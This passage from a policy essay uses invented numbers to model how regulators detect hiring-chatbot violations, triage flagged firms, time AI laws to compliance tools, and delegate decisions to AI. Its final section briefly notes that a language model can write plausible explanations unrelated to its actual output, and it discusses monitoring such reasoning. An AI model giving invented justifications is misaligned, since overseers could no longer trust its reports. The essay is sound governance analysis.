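A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these patterns arise. Suppose questions about pregnancy earn the hiring firm €2,000 a month, because some employers will pay for the answers. If the authority catches the firm, the penalty is €10,000. For another €6,000, the firm can replace the questions with disguised ones that the authority's existing test won't detect, such as whether the applicant expects any long absences next year. In the table, 2,000 firms face the same choice.

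| Chance of detection each month | Average earnings before detection | The firm's most profitable choice | Enforcement cases from 2,000 firms | Time each firm spends in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €40,000 | Offend and keep redesigning | 1,200 a year | All year, every year |
| 10% | €20,000 | Offend and keep redesigning | 2,400 a year | All year, every year |
| 15% | €13,333 | Offend, then stop when caught | 2,000 in total | Nearly 7 months in total |
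| 25% | €8,000 | Comply | None | None |

At a 10% chance of detection, each version of the question earns €20,000 on average, which covers the penalty and the next redesign. At 15%, average earnings cover the penalty but not the redesign as well. The break-even point for redesigning is 12.5%, where average earnings are €16,000. Above 20%, even the first version loses money.

Doubling the chance of detection from 5% to 10% therefore doubles the authority's cases without protecting any applicants. At ten hours per case, the work grows from 12,000 to 24,000 hours a year. An authority that measured its success by the number of violations it found would think it had become twice as effective. Raising the chance of detection to 15% would end the cycle, but an authority might run out of money or give up before then.

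AI also makes redesign cheaper for firms. If a language model can rewrite and test the chatbot's questions for €1,000 instead of €6,000, redesigning pays until the chance of detection reaches about 18%. A 15% chance, which was enough to stop firms before, would now lead to 3,600 cases a year and no lasting improvement. In Jin and colleagues' model, too, the regulator has to invest more to deter redesign when the firm can use AI to cut its redesign costs.

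The model is theoretical, so an authority can't use it to find its own threshold. It also assumes a calculating offender. A five-person firm that has never heard of the rule will probably fix its chatbot after the first letter, so even weak monitoring would help with such firms. The model fits fraudsters better. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* develops a similar argument for competition law and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where evasion is widespread and the conduct is more clearly illegal.

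That article also separates detection from recognition, which means learning what a new kind of violation looks like. Software could help a great deal with recognition among small deployers. Once an official sees that a question about "long absences" is a substitute for one about pregnancy, the authority can add it to its tests and check every chatbot it knows about for it. Each redesign to avoid detection then works for a shorter time, even if the number of inspectors stays the same.

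Higher penalties can reduce the cost of monitoring only if firms can pay them. A 2% chance of paying €100,000 costs a firm as much on average as a 20% chance of paying €10,000, and requires far less monitoring. But a firm with €60,000 in the bank can't pay €100,000, and a wrongful penalty of that size would ruin it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses this trade-off in a model where audits sometimes flag honest applicants. More auditing helps until there is enough to deter cheats. Beyond that point it only produces more false accusations, and eventually honest applicants stop applying. An AI regulator that audited too much could similarly drive out careful firms that can't afford to keep proving their innocence.

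### Reviewing 3,000 of 6,800 flags

In the running example of 100,000 deployers, software produces 6,800 flags, of which 1,900 are correct. Suppose the authority has 15 supervisors, who can review 3,000 flags a year at ten hours per flag. If they choose flags at random, they will find about 838 violators and spend 2,162 reviews on compliant firms. The other 1,062 correctly flagged violators will escape review that year.

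The authority could buy a better tool, but which kind of improvement it pays for makes a large difference.

| Violators the tool catches | Compliant firms it wrongly flags | Total flags | Violators found in 3,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 6,800 | 838 |
| 99% | 5% | 6,880 | 863 |
| 95% | 2% | 3,860 | 1,477 |
| 80% | 1% | 2,580 | 1,600 |

Catching 99% of violators instead of 95% helps very little, because the supervisors can't review all the flags they already have. The tool in the last row misses 400 violators, four times as many as the original tool, yet supervisors using it find almost twice as many because they waste much less time on false positives. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that when human review is the bottleneck, the false positive rate matters as much as the power to detect. An authority with plenty of reviewers might sensibly prefer the 99% tool.

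With the original tool, 3,800 flags remain unreviewed at the end of the first year. If the authority works through them in order, a firm flagged on the last day waits about 15 months for a review. If the software produces as many flags the next year, the wait grows to two and a half years. A compliant firm may struggle to win customers while an investigation is pending, so the authority should close the weakest cases quickly and tell those firms.

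Supervisors could also spend less time on each case. To clear all 6,800 flags, they would have to average 4.4 hours per flag. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this kind of pressure mathematically for office work in which AI writes a draft and a person checks it. When the queue is long, time spent on one draft delays every other task, so reviewers rationally let more drafts through unchecked and examine the rest less carefully. Some mistakes then return as extra work, which for a regulator would be appeals, refunds and lawsuits.

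Suppose an AI summary cuts each review to four hours, but one decision in ten comes back on appeal and takes another 40. The average is then eight hours, so reviewing the 6,800 flags would take 54,400 hours, and the 15 supervisors have only 30,000. They would still fall behind, though more slowly than before.

Those appeals can lengthen the wait even at an authority with time to spare. In the standard formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, waiting time depends partly on the average of the squared time per case, so a few very long cases increase it disproportionately. If every case took exactly ten hours before the switch to AI summaries and staff were busy half the time, the switch would reduce the average work per case by 20% but increase the average wait by 73%. If staff had been busy 90% of the time, the switch would shorten the wait by 26%, because the lighter workload would matter more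 than the occasional long appeal. An authority that reports only the average time per case, as the FCA did with its six-minute figure, may not notice either effect.

Ranking the flags so that officials start with the most suspicious would help, but the ranking will favour violations that resemble past ones, and violations change. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) models an enforcer that must keep exploring because conditions shift and offenders adjust to the monitoring. The 15 supervisors could reserve 300 of their 3,000 reviews for firms chosen at random from all 100,000. On average, they would find 6 violators this way, compared with 84 if they reviewed 300 random flags. But without some random checks, the authority may not learn that its tool has stopped working.

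### Laws that wait for a tool

O'Keefe and Frazier propose delaying some AI laws until software can do the checking. They call this an "automatability trigger" and see it as a possible bargain between people who want to regulate now and people who fear regulating too early. They say they generally disagree with each other on that question.

Their example is a law against exporting the parameters of certain dangerous AI models without permission. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated system could identify the models it covers. The system would have to meet four conditions:

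- wrongly include no more than 1% of the models that the law doesn't cover, and miss no more than 1% of those it does
- cost at most $10,000 per model
- be available to every affected firm on fair terms
- produce a summary that a person can easily review

The proposal would limit every firm's checking costs, whereas a computing threshold mostly ensures that only rich firms pay them. Software companies would also learn from the proposal that a market for such a tool was coming.

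A tool that only just met the accuracy condition would produce 1,980 correct flags and 980 wrong ones across the 100,000 deployers. The 15 supervisors could just about review all 2,960 in a year. A third of the flagged firms would still be innocent, so the tool would be accurate enough for starting investigations but far too inaccurate for issuing fines.

Existing tools pass the price test easily. A judge model can assess a chatbot's answers to five questions for about a cent. The accuracy test is much harder. None of the five judges that Liu and colleagues compared met both 1% limits, and the only one that missed no bad replies wrongly flagged nearly half of the good ones. Graders of document checks often disagree about the right answer, so a 1% error rate is hard even to define.

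The authority would also have to prove that a tool meets the standard. Even if the tool made no mistakes in testing, the authority would need about 300 compliant examples and 300 violations to be 95% confident that each error rate was below 1%. Collecting 300 confirmed violations could take years under a new law that nobody has enforced yet. Artificial examples would be quicker to produce, but they may look quite different from firms' real conduct.

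A tool that passes may not stay accurate. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* found that good scores on a fixed test substantially overstated how well software for detecting money laundering in Bitcoin transactions would work in practice, because the patterns changed over time. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample text has no provision for suspending the law if the tool later falls below the standard, but a trigger for small deployers should include one.

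False flags add up when a law has many duties. If software checks 20 duties and wrongly flags 1% of compliant firms on each, independently of the others, it will flag about 18% of fully compliant firms at least once. A legislature would need to apply the limit to the whole check, or activate each duty when a tool for it is ready. A tool that checks whether a chatbot tells users it is an AI could probably pass such a test soon, while one that checks whether a hiring score is unlawfully biased would take longer.

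Some laws might never take effect. In O'Keefe and Frazier's example, the software decides whether the law covers a model, a question researchers in New York couldn't answer about employers. Opponents of a bill could keep it from taking effect by adding a trigger to a duty they know software can't check.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several weaknesses. Dangerous abilities might arrive before the tools that check for them, and the law would then come too late. Measuring how much a tool saves firms would be difficult. Someone trying to build a model that can design pathogens could use the evaluation tool to measure progress. Their related proposal would give legal credit to firms that use approved compliance software, but would exclude any firm that fed the software misleading information. Their companion article in the legal publication Lawfare adds that the sample text does not require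 the commerce secretary to make the finding, so a hostile administration could delay the law for years.

The same article argues that waiting is fairly safe, because AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous. That argument is reasonable for pathogens but doesn't work for hiring software, since even a crude scoring program can reject women unfairly. The delay would harm applicants, and a law that requires some paperwork now could be better for them than one in 2030 that is cheap to comply with.

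### How close compliance can get to free

In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), law professor Paul Ohm predicts that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations so close to zero that lawmakers can ignore it. Compliance work consists largely of reading rules, assessing risks and writing reports, which language models do well. Ohm goes through the EU's AI Act and argues that software could at least partly automate every supposedly burdensome duty. Small firms would benefit too, by hiring cheap consultancies that rely on AI.

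Ohm's prediction covers the cost of the paperwork and judgement involved in complying, but not the cost of changing a firm's product or conduct as a law requires. If software cut the hiring firm's documentation bill from €8,000 to €100, that would support his claim. If the documents then showed that the chatbot marked women down, the firm might have to rebuild its scoring and lose a month's sales, worth €50,000. Ohm would not count the rebuilding or the lost sales.

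He also expects compliance to be hard to automate when rules are ambiguous or require tasks such as consulting the public or getting a board to scrutinize a decision. O'Keefe and Frazier agree with much of his essay but expect the remaining costs to be larger than he does, partly because software couldn't shorten a delay such as a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release. They also point out that costs haven't reached zero yet, so his forecast doesn't settle what to require in the meantime.

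AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* asked three chatbots to estimate the work involved in new AI rules and concluded that official estimates were too low. For one proposed reporting rule, the official estimate was 333 hours in the first year, while Claude estimated 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. These results are weak evidence against Ohm because the highest is about four times the lowest, ChatGPT's is below the official figure, and none measures what a firm would spend if it used AI to do the work.

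A better reason for caution is that cheaper tools can lead courts and lawmakers to demand more. Ohm himself uses an example from EU law, which lets copyright owners forbid some kinds of data mining if they do so in a "machine-readable" form. A trial court in Hamburg reasoned that ordinary terms of service can qualify, because language models can now read them. A company that copies millions of web pages might therefore have to check the terms on every site, which would have been absurd when people had to read them. Ohm also warns that lawmakers may write rules too complex for people to understand.

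Regulators also learn less from paperwork that is cheap to produce. When a risk assessment took two weeks to write, it was some evidence that somebody had thought about the risks. If software can write one in two minutes, a careless firm's documents will look much like a careful firm's. Ohm is probably right that small firms will save a lot of money on documents, but the cost to regulators of checking whether the documents are true will offset some of that saving.

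### Deciding what to delegate

An authority that can't review everything will be tempted to let AI make more of the decisions. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies. Legislatures give power to agencies that have more expertise and may have different aims, and courts have to oversee decisions they don't fully understand. People who rely on AI for governance face a similar difficulty.

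Caputo draws five lessons:

- An agency needs enough freedom to use its expertise and enough oversight to keep it to its purpose.
- Delegation should be specific and limited, and people should keep some decisions for themselves.
- Procedures, such as giving reasons and considering all the evidence, can partly make up for an overseer's lack of expertise.
- People affected by a decision should have a say, partly because they know things the decision-maker doesn't.
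- Relying on somebody else's greater competence can be sensible.

One of Caputo's examples resembles the problem of the 3,000 reviews. An AI company has limited staff to look for weaknesses in its models, and he thinks an AI could reasonably decide where to send them, as long as it explained its choices and a person approved any large shift. An authority could let software choose most of its inspections under the same conditions. A bad choice wastes ten hours of an official's time and some of the firm's, which is much less harmful than a wrongful suspension.

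The requirement to give reasons needs more care with AI than with agencies. American courts expect an agency to give its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards, but a language model can easily write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its output. Caputo suggests monitoring the model's reasoning and studying its internal workings. For a small deployer, evidence that it can check would be more useful. The Tax, Wealth, and Risk Management Graduate Program Blog makes this point about tax audits: a bare risk score of 94 is no use to an examiner, who could investigate a note that a company's payroll doesn't fit the scale of its business.

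Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and notes that administrative law doesn't fit every problem in AI governance. This limit matters a lot for small firms because courts usually review an agency's decision only if somebody sues, and a small firm seldom sues over a small fine. An authority that delegated such fines to software could go for years without a judge reviewing one. It would need to pay an independent reviewer to check a random sample of the fines, including those that firms had already paid.
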